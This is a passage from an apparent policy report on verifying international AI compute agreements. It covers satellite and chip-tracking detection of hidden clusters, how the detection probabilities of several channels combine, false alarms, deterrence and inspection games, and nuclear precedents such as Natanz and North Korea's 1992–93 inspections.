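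A Prover could also hide one large site. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it might build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant to mask its electricity use. States already have ways to detect underground construction, and waste heat is hard to mask completely. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a Verifier could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be hard to conceal. The cluster in the example is near the bottom of that range.

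Some of these methods also need the monitored country's cooperation. Satellites need no permission, but aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and power companies have to share their data unless spies obtain it covertly.

### Following chips and money

Sales records can reveal chips that no camera could find. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings housing only about 15 percent, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million to an owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It is 50 times the size of the cluster in the example.

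Customs records might show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centers need, but smugglers try to keep chips out of these records or disguise their destination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate does not appear in those sources.

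The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese procurement records, trade data and company records to trace individual purchases. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months for $1.7 million, or around $30,000 each. It also identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. At that price, the shipments would contain about 450 chips. Investigators can evidently map a smuggling route in detail while seeing very little of the total trade.

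At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, enough to attract a bank's attention if one buyer paid for them all, though shell companies could split the purchase. Baker and colleagues also suggest looking at suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centers need. A state that makes its own chips can avoid customs, and its banks and suppliers may help keep the secret.

Much of this information is scattered among agencies and companies. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the US Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to find out who is smuggling AI chips and where the chips go, then share leads with industry. An AI regime would need a similar arrangement, because a customs officer may not know which clusters a state has declared.

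### Human sources and intercepted messages

Photographs and purchase records rarely show what a building is for, but an intercepted message or a person who works there might. A careful Prover can control messages more easily than workers, because it can encrypt or forbid messages. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest cluster that signals intelligence could find, because concealment can suppress the signals.

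It is hard to run a secret AI project without relying on people, some of whom, such as cooling technicians and hardware vendors, may have no loyalty to it. An intelligence service can seek out a useful person and offer them money or a new life abroad.

Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal by a former case officer, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. The views are the author's, not the agency's. As AI makes good technical collection cheap, many countries will have it, so a well-placed agent will give a country something its rivals lack. AI will also produce many convincing fakes, which intelligence services can check against sources they have tested over years. If AI makes electronic messages less secure, spies can return to older methods, such as hiding a memory card in a discarded paper cup.

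But Mulligan also expects AI to make spying harder. Cameras and small drones could follow every suspected intelligence officer, and software could identify anyone who brushed past one in the street. Agents could use AI to invent plausible reports and forge documents to support them. Human sources may therefore become more valuable partly because reliable ones are scarcer, and that scarcity would not help a Verifier find more hidden clusters.

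Recruiting sources may be easier in AI than in other fields. Mulligan observes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, and that some care less about which country leads than about whether AI endangers everyone. But case officers have to recognise a useful remark about chip manufacturing or model training, so Mulligan thinks they all need basic training in AI.

### Permission to watch

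During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made satellite observation an accepted part of arms control. The 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, stated that each side would use its national technical means to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately conceal anything to impede them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, contained similar promises. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

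Neither treaty defined national technical means, but both required states to use them in line with international law. The treaties' promises protected satellites from attack or jamming, but not spies, whom each side kept arresting.

Some treaties also made satellites more useful. Under START, signed in 1991, each side could ask the other several times a year to bring mobile missile launchers or heavy bombers into the open, where satellites could count them.

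Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI agreements include similar commitments. A state might promise not to camouflage cooling equipment or disguise a data center's power supply. These promises would reveal less than similar ones did for missiles, because AI chips normally sit indoors and housing them under a roof is not deliberate concealment. A state could still break the promise, but camouflaging a cooling tower would then be a violation in itself, even if nobody could prove what was inside the building.

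International agencies may receive intelligence from states, but they do not spy. The IAEA's statute invites members to provide helpful information, and the agency used American satellite images in its dispute with North Korea in the early 1990s. It also studies satellite images to assess states' declarations and plan inspections. Its inspectors depend on the consent of the states they visit, and a government that expected them to recruit agents or tap phones would have good reason to keep them out.

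The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s shows the danger of letting governments use inspections for spying. American intelligence used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's government, and press reports exposed this in early 1999. The revelations damaged the commission's standing, and the Security Council replaced it that December. Hans Blix, who led its successor, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the new body give them none in return.

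### Natanz and the uranium documents

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. When the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Natanz in February 2003, Iran showed him a plant for enriching uranium.

Accounts differ on what intelligence agencies already knew. American officials have said they were watching the site before the announcement. Some journalists have reported that Israel gave the group its information, while the group credits its own network inside Iran. If governments did know, they kept this from the public, perhaps to protect a source or to learn more. A Verifier that relies on national intelligence has to accept that states may delay sharing what they know.

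The announcement was useful because it named a place that inspectors could visit, so they did not have to trust the opposition group, which wanted to discredit Iran's government. Building the plant in secret was not automatically a breach, because under the arrangement then in force Iran did not have to declare a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI regime could avoid this problem by requiring states to declare large data centers before construction begins.

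Intelligence about Iraq failed a similar test. In January 2003, President George W. Bush said in his State of the Union address that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. The IAEA had been asking the United States for evidence since December, and in early February it received copies of documents that appeared to show a deal with Niger. Its inspectors soon found that the documents were forged. One letter, dated 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

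ElBaradei told the Security Council on March 7 that the documents were not authentic and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence about Iraq's interest in uranium, and an official British review in 2004 accepted this. Britain did not share that intelligence with the inspectors, so they could never test it as they had tested the documents.

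### Unequal eyes and secret sources

Only a few states have intelligence services that can watch the whole world. Others have to rely on allies or on commercial satellites, which can show objects less than a meter across. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI, a private research group, combines such images with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines to estimate a data center's computing capacity. This works well where permits are public, but a government building a secret cluster is unlikely to publish them.

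States with good intelligence often cannot reveal how they got it. A detailed accusation could help the accused state identify an informant or find a tapped cable, while a vague one gives other governments no reason to believe it. After the false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, those governments have good reason to ask for evidence they can check. An intelligence service might share the address of a suspected AI computing cluster without saying how it got the address, provided that inspectors can then visit the site.

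A state can also use the monitoring of an agreement to spy on a rival's economy or armed forces. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a state could combine compliance data with satellite images, job advertisements and supply records to infer when a rival will finish a model. It might also learn how quickly the rival could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Agreed safeguards can limit what inspectors take away, but not what intelligence services infer from other sources. A Prover that fears this will offer less data, and the Verifier, still in doubt, may then demand more access.

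### Would anyone find a large covert project?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centers that the other's auditors can inspect. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide easily, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. The group calculates that if China trained a dangerous AI on the missing 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

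Even 1 percent of the world's chips is a large number. A reader's comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, if it started a year before the deal, could secretly acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, 75 times the hidden cluster in the example. These figures cover what China could acquire before any later discovery, and the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

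In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group puts the chance that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent. In the other 90 percent of cases, the project might be caught, or it might stay hidden but progress too slowly, since the group expects it to have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The group puts the chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040 much higher, at about 50 percent.

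These figures are less reassuring about the deployment rule. A developer that already has an unevaluated model does not need years of secret research. It could serve the model from 20,000 hidden chips as soon as they were running, so intelligence would have to find the site within weeks or months to be of much use.

Harack and colleagues found that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could probably verify many international AI agreements without speculative advances, although some would require major investment.

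Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They argue that an inspector cannot count AI capabilities like missiles, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They also point to evasion of American export controls. In 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes these points.

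The smuggling evidence is strong reason to doubt that sales records would reveal every chip. But it comes from controls that China opposes and few officials enforce, whereas an agreement could give inspectors access to factories and data centers on both sides. Dodge and Hochberg themselves propose that the United States and its allies deny chips to China, including chips already in circulation. This would require finding many of the same hidden chips with less access than a treaty's inspectors would have.

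The two sides also disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable, and better satellites cannot settle that. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

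## How the chances of detection combine

A government that has decided how much doubt it can accept must also work out how much doubt its channels leave. That depends on each channel's detection probability, which is the chance that it detects a given violation within a stated period. These probabilities must cover the same period to be combined. The examples below use one year unless stated otherwise.

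### Several channels, one check

Suppose several channels look for the same violation. The first notices it with probability d₁, the second with probability d₂, and so on. The violation stays hidden only if they all miss it. If the channels fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all of them miss is the product of the separate chances. At least one channel therefore notices the violation with probability

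D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

The formulas for rechecking random segments and for counting insiders are special cases where every d is the same. Several mediocre channels can together catch most violations. For example, four that each catch 30 percent will together catch 76 percent.

The formula does not work across different checks, because the violator will pick the weakest one. The regime's detection probability is roughly the lowest D among its checks. For the developer with 20,000 chips, excellent meters on the declared chips would only make a hidden site more attractive. Baker and colleagues note that a violator might still accept a higher risk of detection if the safer route cost too much. For example, a hidden site needs new chips, while the declared chips are already running.

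The next table applies both rules to two of the four checks. The numbers are made up only to show the arithmetic, and we assume the other two checks are harder to get past.

| Channel | Misuse of declared clusters | Hidden clusters | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical verification | 0.8 | 0 | |
| Audits | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Whistleblowers | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| National intelligence | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
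| Technical verification alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| The three institutional channels | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| All four channels | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the scheme used only technical verification, the developer would move to a hidden site and run no risk of detection. With only institutional checks, it would misuse its declared chips, and auditors, colleagues and spies would have a 42 percent chance of noticing. The layered scheme raises the chance of detection to 70 percent because devices are good at detecting misuse of declared chips, which the institutions are more likely to miss.

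A Verifier with money to spend should look first at the lower figure.

| Improvement to the layered scheme | Declared clusters | Hidden clusters | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Devices improve from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Audits improve from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Whistleblowers report hidden sites more often, 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
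| Intelligence finds hidden sites more often, 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chip tracking, a new channel, finds 0.3 of hidden sites | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Better devices and audits make no difference here, because the developer would not have taken that route anyway. Devices that caught only half of the misuse would have given the same result of 0.70. This is mildly encouraging, because moderately effective devices will probably arrive long before excellent ones.

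For hidden sites, improving the stronger channel raises the total chance of detection slightly more than improving the weaker one by the same amount. Raising the chance that intelligence finds a site by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the total, while the same increase for whistleblowing adds 0.05. This is because an improvement in one channel helps only when the other misses the site, and whistleblowers miss it more often than intelligence does.

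### When channels fail together

These totals assume that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that intelligence on hidden sites comes mainly from human sources. Suppose also that the violator has a 30 percent chance of silencing both these sources and any whistleblowers with one measure, such as staffing the site with a few loyal people who rarely leave, and that the channels find nothing when this happens. The overall chance of finding the site then falls from 0.70 to 0.7 × 0.70, or 0.49. For declared clusters, the chance of detection falls only from 0.88 to 0.87, because the devices and auditors still work.

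The size of the fall depends on what the original 0.4 and 0.5 describe. The calculation treats them as the channels' chances of detecting violators who fail to silence anyone. If they were instead averages over all violators, the chances of detecting those who fail to silence anyone would have to be higher, and the combined figure would be 0.61. Combining the averages as if the channels were independent would still overstate the chance of detection by nine percentage points.

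A shared weakness also limits how much more channels of the same kind can help. If there is a 30 percent chance that staff stay silent, no number of channels that rely on them can raise detection above 70 percent. Adding interviews that catch half of all violations when staff are willing to talk would raise the chance of detection from 0.49 to 0.60. Adding chip tracking that catches only a fifth of violations, but does not depend on staff, would raise it from 0.49 to 0.59.

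Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but the three that rely on people share a weakness. A small, carefully chosen team would make whistleblower programmes and interviews less effective, and a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to recruit anyone from that team.

Devices can share weaknesses too. If one supplier makes the processors in the network taps, the power meters and the recomputation servers, a single hidden flaw could disable all three. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes repeating computations on several kinds of trusted machine, so that a flaw in one kind would make their results disagree. Similarly, if auditors rely on the company's own logs and the company has falsified them, the audit will only repeat the company's account, however many auditors sign the report.

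Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recorded permitted work used to set a power monitor's alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training from 100 percent to zero. The monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of openly run training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. An operator who could contaminate the recordings for one chip could probably do so for every chip, and 10,000 monitors would then all fail together.

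### What an alarm is worth

Channels also raise alarms about honest Provers. Models of imperfect inspection, such as those in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), therefore have two error rates: the chance of a false alarm when the party obeys the rule, and the chance of no alarm when it breaks the rule. Adding channels makes a missed violation less likely but a false alarm more likely. If each of four independent channels has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest Prover has a 19 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm.

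The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how common violations are (the base rate). Suppose that 1 percent of developers break the rule in a given year, and that a channel flags half of the violators and 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 yearly reviews, it would flag 50 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 compliant cases, so only 50 of the 545 alarms, or 9 percent, would be genuine. If a second, independent channel had the same error rates, both channels would flag about 25 violations and 25 compliant cases, so a case flagged by both would have about a 50 percent chance of being a violation.

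Each alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by the ratio of the detection probability to the false alarm rate, which is 10 in this example. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would make one alarm as informative as two are now. Low false alarm rates may therefore be worth more than high detection rates. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data centers caught at least 87 percent of even the best-disguised training runs over a day, with false alarms in only 0.1 percent of runs. Its ratio is 870, so at a base rate of 1 percent, a single alarm would imply a 90 percent chance of a violation, provided that real data centers behaved like the simulation and no permitted work had the same rhythm as training.

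A channel's failure to raise an alarm is also evidence. If only one of the four channels raises an alarm, and each of the other three had an even chance of detecting a real violation, the probability of a violation is only about 1.5 percent, hardly higher than before the alarm. But silence counts as evidence only if the channel could have detected the violation. For example, normal power readings at a declared data center are no reason to doubt a tip about a warehouse in another province.

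Two alarms from the same kind of device may have the same innocent cause. When Kimpson set up a monitor with recordings from a single session, it flagged an average of 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. A routine software update could also set off every monitor in a building. An investigator should treat those alarms as one piece of evidence. A monitor's alarm and an engineer's report are much less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

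### Acting on one alarm or waiting for two

Suppose the Verifier has four independent channels, each of which detects 50 percent of violators and falsely flags 5 percent of honest developers. If it acts on any alarm, it catches 94 percent of violators but also accuses 19 percent of honest developers. If it waits for at least two alarms, it catches 69 percent of violators and accuses 1.4 percent of honest developers. If 1 percent of developers are violators, waiting raises the share of accusations that are correct from 5 to 33 percent. The share stays below 50 percent because four channels can be paired in six ways, so false alarms have more chances to coincide.

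Requiring two alarms before acting reduces the chance of detection by a larger proportion when few channels can detect the violation. In the invented example, only whistleblowers and intelligence can reveal a hidden site, so requiring both would reduce detection from 0.70 to 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. For declared clusters, requiring any two of the four channels would reduce it from 0.88 to 0.35. A uniform two-alarm rule would therefore cause the largest proportional loss where detection is already weakest. The Verifier can avoid much of this loss by letting one alarm start an inexpensive inquiry and reserving penalties for findings with more support.

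### How much detection deters

A Verifier does not have to catch every violator if the risk of being caught is enough to put most of them off. Suppose a violation brings a gain G if it goes unpunished and a loss P if the Verifier proves it, both compared with obeying the rule. The violator expects (1 − D)G − DP, so cheating does not pay if

D > G ÷ (G + P)

D must exceed 50 percent if the penalty equals the gain, but only 20 percent if the penalty is four times the gain. The layered scheme's D of 0.70 deters anyone whose penalty is at least 43 percent of the gain. After the common-cause failure reduces D to 0.49, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain. No penalty is large enough to deter when D is zero, as it was for hidden sites under the purely technical scheme.

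D in this condition is the chance of a finding that leads to the penalty, not just the chance of an alarm. If the Verifier punishes only when two channels agree, D for the hidden site in the example is 0.20. The formula also assumes that a violator who is caught loses the gain. A developer that had already won customers with an unevaluated model might keep them even after being caught, and then D would have to exceed G ÷ P.

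Mistakenly punishing honest parties weakens deterrence, because obeying the rule no longer guarantees that they avoid the penalty. If an honest developer faces the penalty with probability F, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises to (G + FP) ÷ (G + P). If the gain and penalty are equal and the Verifier punishes after any alarm, including 19 percent of honest developers, it needs a detection probability of about 60 percent instead of 50.

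*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both race and get 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter it. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. A government that fears its rival is reckless or mistaken may want a much higher chance of detection than is needed to deter a calculating one.

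Detection also has to come in time. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the rival has w months in which a response would still help, the chance of a timely finding is

D = 1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's example, w, the time a secret project would need to catch up, is 12 months at the start of the pause. The follower's computing power keeps growing while its AI research stands still, so a project that starts later will catch up faster. After 24 months of the pause, w is 5.7 months, and monitoring that had a 32 percent chance of a timely finding at the start would have a 17 percent chance. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the 12-month case.

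More monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than cooperation is worth to it. At the cost Gan assumes, the most monitoring both would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of timely detection at the start, and the agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement altogether. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every finding is true, but false alarms could lead two countries to race even if both had complied.

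A regime can meet the threshold by reducing the gain from a violation as well as by improving detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when breaking it first adds the least to a country's chance of winning the AI race. If the penalty equals the original gain, halving the gain lowers the necessary detection probability from 50 to 33 percent. For the deployment rule, a regulator might reduce the gain by forcing a developer to withdraw any model it launched without an evaluation.

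### When the inspector chooses where to look

The calculations so far treat D as fixed, but Verifiers decide where to send inspectors, and violators try to anticipate them. Inspection games model this contest mathematically. In the simple version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), an inspection costs the inspector k and earns a reward r if it uncovers a crime. The offender gains g from the crime whether or not they are inspected, and pays a penalty p if they are. If either side behaves predictably, the other can exploit it, so both randomise. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects with probability g ÷ p and the other side offends with probability k ÷ r. At these rates, both crime and inspection break even on average.

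Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. A harsher penalty reduces inspections but not offending, because inspectors inspect less once offending becomes less attractive. If an inspection costs a tenth of the inspector's reward for catching an offender, the offending rate stays at 10 percent whatever the penalty. Cheaper inspections would lower that rate, as would a binding commitment to inspect slightly more often than g ÷ p, even when violations seem rare. A law or treaty could provide that commitment by setting a minimum inspection rate.

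Commitment also helps when inspections are limited. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) examines a game, first studied by Melvin Dresher, in which the inspector has fewer visits than periods and the inspected party can count them. Suppose the inspector has one visit to a developer for two months, a violation takes one month, and the gain from cheating undetected equals the penalty for being caught. If the visit always came in the same month, the developer could cheat in the other. If the inspector commits to visiting in the first month with a probability slightly above one third, the developer does better to obey the rule that month and hope the visit comes then, so that it can cheat safely in the second. Michael Maschler showed more generally that, with such a commitment, the inspected party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. An AI regime should therefore avoid a published quota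 that inspectors can use up before the year ends.

Similar logic applies to choosing where to inspect. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Kilgour and Avenhaus worked out in 1994 how an inspector should divide limited resources among several independent parties. A Verifier has the same problem when dividing resources among different checks. Suppose its one team would have an 80 percent chance of catching misuse of declared clusters if it spent the whole year on them, and a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden site if it spent the year searching. Suppose also that each chance is proportional to the time spent. Dividing the year equally gives chances of 40 percent and 20 percent, so the violator would choose the hidden site. The best division is one third of the year on declared clusters and two thirds on the search, which gives about a 27 percent chance for each.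 The team should spend more time on the task it is worse at, because the violator would otherwise exploit that weakness.

### Measured numbers and guesses

For AI, researchers have measured detection probabilities almost only for devices and recomputation on known chips, and the tests were narrow. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, as did Kimpson, whose AI workloads all used one model with 168 million parameters, very small by current standards. Kimpson's monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was serving that model, but this part of the test lasted only 28 minutes, so the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. Karvonen and colleagues measured error rates for recomputing a model's answers. These rates are more relevant to the deployment rule, but they were not measured against a developer with thousands of chips and a strong motive to cheat.

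Nobody has measured how often audits, whistleblowers or intelligence services catch violations of AI rules. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence are. The evidence from Indian factories and corporate fraud shows that auditors' incentives matter and that insiders often expose wrongdoing, but it gives no detection rate for secret data centers. The estimate in *Introducing Plan A* that 98.5 percent of existing chips could be located is a judgement by forecasters. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the same group calls its model of covert projects a "best guess" and expects that further work could improve it significantly.

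The base rate and the chance of a common-cause failure are even harder to estimate. A few large developers and two or three major powers will not produce enough known violations for reliable statistics, and violations that stay hidden will not be counted. Agreed exercises could help estimate some of the other numbers. For instance, a team might try to run forbidden work on declared chips, or set up a small undeclared site, while the Verifier looked for it without advance warning. Volunteers would not face the same pressure to stay silent as real employees, so the results would be more informative about devices and satellites than about whistleblowers.

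Until better figures exist, a Verifier can vary each estimate and see which ones change the regime's detection probability. In the invented example with independent channels, that probability stays at 0.70 for any device figure between 0.5 and 1. It rises from 0.52 to 0.82 when the figure for intelligence on hidden sites rises from 0.2 to 0.7. If a real regime resembled the example, the device figure would matter least, even though it is the best measured.

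## How a tip or anomaly becomes a finding

If one alarm is enough to start an inquiry but not to justify a penalty, the Verifier has to gather more evidence, usually from a different channel, until it can either clear the developer or say which rule the developer broke.

### Five responses to ambiguous evidence

Baker and colleagues describe five responses to inconclusive evidence, each more costly than the one before. They say little about who would order each response, so the last column of the table is based on the usual division of powers among inspectors, regulators and governments.

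| Response | Main cost | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A few days, which a violator could use to hide evidence | The Verifier's own staff |
| Focused investigation | More inspectors, analysts and recomputation; disruption for the Prover | The head of the inspectorate, within the access already agreed |
| More intrusive checks | Possible leaks of code, data or algorithms | A regulator or court; between states, the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation |
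| Precautionary pause | Lost computing time, even if the Prover is innocent | A regulator with emergency powers; between states, the Verifier can demand it but the host government has to carry it out |
| Partial penalty | Some innocent parties pay | A regulator or court; between states, the governments that enforce the agreement |

Many anomalies have ordinary explanations, and asking a question may be enough to reveal them. A permanent commission of experts helps states ask such questions without making an accusation. The START treaty had one, with American and Russian members who met in confidence and decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the two sides settled their disputes over the treaty through the commission and ordinary diplomacy.

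In a focused investigation, the Verifier uses its normal methods more intensively on the suspicious area. It might recheck more of the work from one cluster, interview more of its staff or assign more satellites to one district. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by taking a new inventory of all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of such an investigation also gives the Prover a reason to keep its records in order.

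More intrusive checks weaken the protection of the Prover's secrets. A compliance test could release a few kilobytes of detail instead of only a pass or a fail. That is too little to contain a large model's weights, but it might reveal an algorithm or some training data. People could also examine the declaration directly, starting with the Prover's own employees. In the extreme case, the Verifier's staff would read the code.

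A pause means switching off some or all of the declared clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour in one cost estimate. At that rate, idling the developer's 20,000 chips would cost $960,000 a day, not counting any lost customers. The pause would stop a violation on those chips but not one at a hidden site. If the verification equipment can disable chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve using it that way.

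A partial penalty could be a reduced fine, or a full fine imposed with some probability. Without partial penalties, a Prover could split a serious violation into many small ones, each too ambiguous to punish.

### How one channel directs another

Cueing means using a signal from one channel to decide what to check through another, which can greatly reduce the work. Suppose 0.1 percent of a developer's records are false. The Verifier would need to recheck about 3,000 records at random for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. An engineer then reports that all the false records come from one cluster in one week, and the cluster's records from that week make up 1 percent of the total. If the report is right, a tenth of those records are false, and 29 rechecks among them would give the same chance. The Verifier doesn't have to trust the engineer, because the rechecks will show whether the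 report is right.

The records must still exist when the tip arrives. Storing customers' requests and the model's answers costs roughly 0.01 percent as much as running the model. But the data may be sensitive, so Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might keep it for only a few days if nothing looks wrong. A tip about the previous month would then come too late. The developer could keep a random sample for longer, and start keeping everything once the Verifier reports a discrepancy.

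A power anomaly can help the Verifier decide whom to interview. If a row of servers drew full power on a night when the schedule listed them as idle, the Verifier can ask the people who allocate those servers and the technicians on duty what was running. One of them might name a project, and an auditor could then look for its budget and the manager who approved it. Auditors may also be the first to notice an anomaly. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Those simulations would be a good place for the Verifier to start recomputing.

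Intelligence agencies can name a site for inspectors to visit. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these national agencies rather than from its own work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that IAEA inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often in states that have accepted an additional protocol, because visits are politically easier there.

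Inspectors' findings can also guide intelligence services. If a developer's purchase records show 3,000 more chips than inspectors can find, an intelligence service knows how many chips to look for and which suppliers and shippers to investigate first.

### Protecting the source during an inspection

If inspectors came only after tips, every visit would reveal that someone had informed on the developer. Routine random inspections hide which visits follow tips. Suppose the Verifier makes 12 random visits a month and adds one because of a tip. If the visits look alike, the developer has a 1 in 13 chance of guessing which one the tip prompted.

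A visit will stand out from the others if inspectors go straight to one rack and ask for the logs from one night. They can hide which records interest them by asking for records from several racks and nights, though this creates some unnecessary work.

This kind of cover helps little when very few people knew. If three engineers knew about a hidden model and inspectors find it, all three will come under suspicion. The Verifier could wait until a meter reading or a scheduled audit gives it another reason to look, and then rely entirely on that evidence. But the violation would continue in the meantime, so the Verifier has to weigh the danger to the source against the danger from the model.

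The Prover may also want proof that random inspections really are random, because it fears the Verifier will use them for spying. A public lottery would provide that proof but leave no room for visits based on tips. One compromise is to give the Verifier a fixed number of visits to places of its choice and require it to use them all, whether or not it has received tips. The developer would know that the inspectors had chosen the site, but not whether anyone had reported it.

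### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. In May, North Korea reported in its first declaration that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, which can fuel nuclear weapons, from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

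The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it. By July, the results contradicted North Korea's declaration. They suggested that the plutonium had been separated in several operations rather than one, and the waste did not match the plutonium. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, compared the two to gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). North Korea appeared to have more plutonium and more waste than it had shown, but the inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

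The inspectors now had a reason to look for waste. A state can hide a few kilograms of plutonium in a space the size of a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Another government had also told the agency about possible waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and in September North Korea let agency officials visit two places there. The officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey.

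Satellite images taken during construction then showed that the building had a lower storey, which landscaping had since concealed. Other images showed a second site laid out like a waste store, where North Korea was covering the ground with earth, removing the road and planting trees. Fischer says the images came from the United States.

The agency escalated slowly. At a meeting that began in late November, it asked to return informally, under an earlier North Korean invitation. It sent senior officials in January 1993, and then an inspection team that spent nearly two weeks in discussions. On February 9, Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, a measure the agency had never used at an undeclared location.

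North Korea, which had also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party, replied that the sites were military. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This was a strong answer because the case did not depend on trusting American intelligence. The images showed where the agency might find something that its samples had already shown to be missing.

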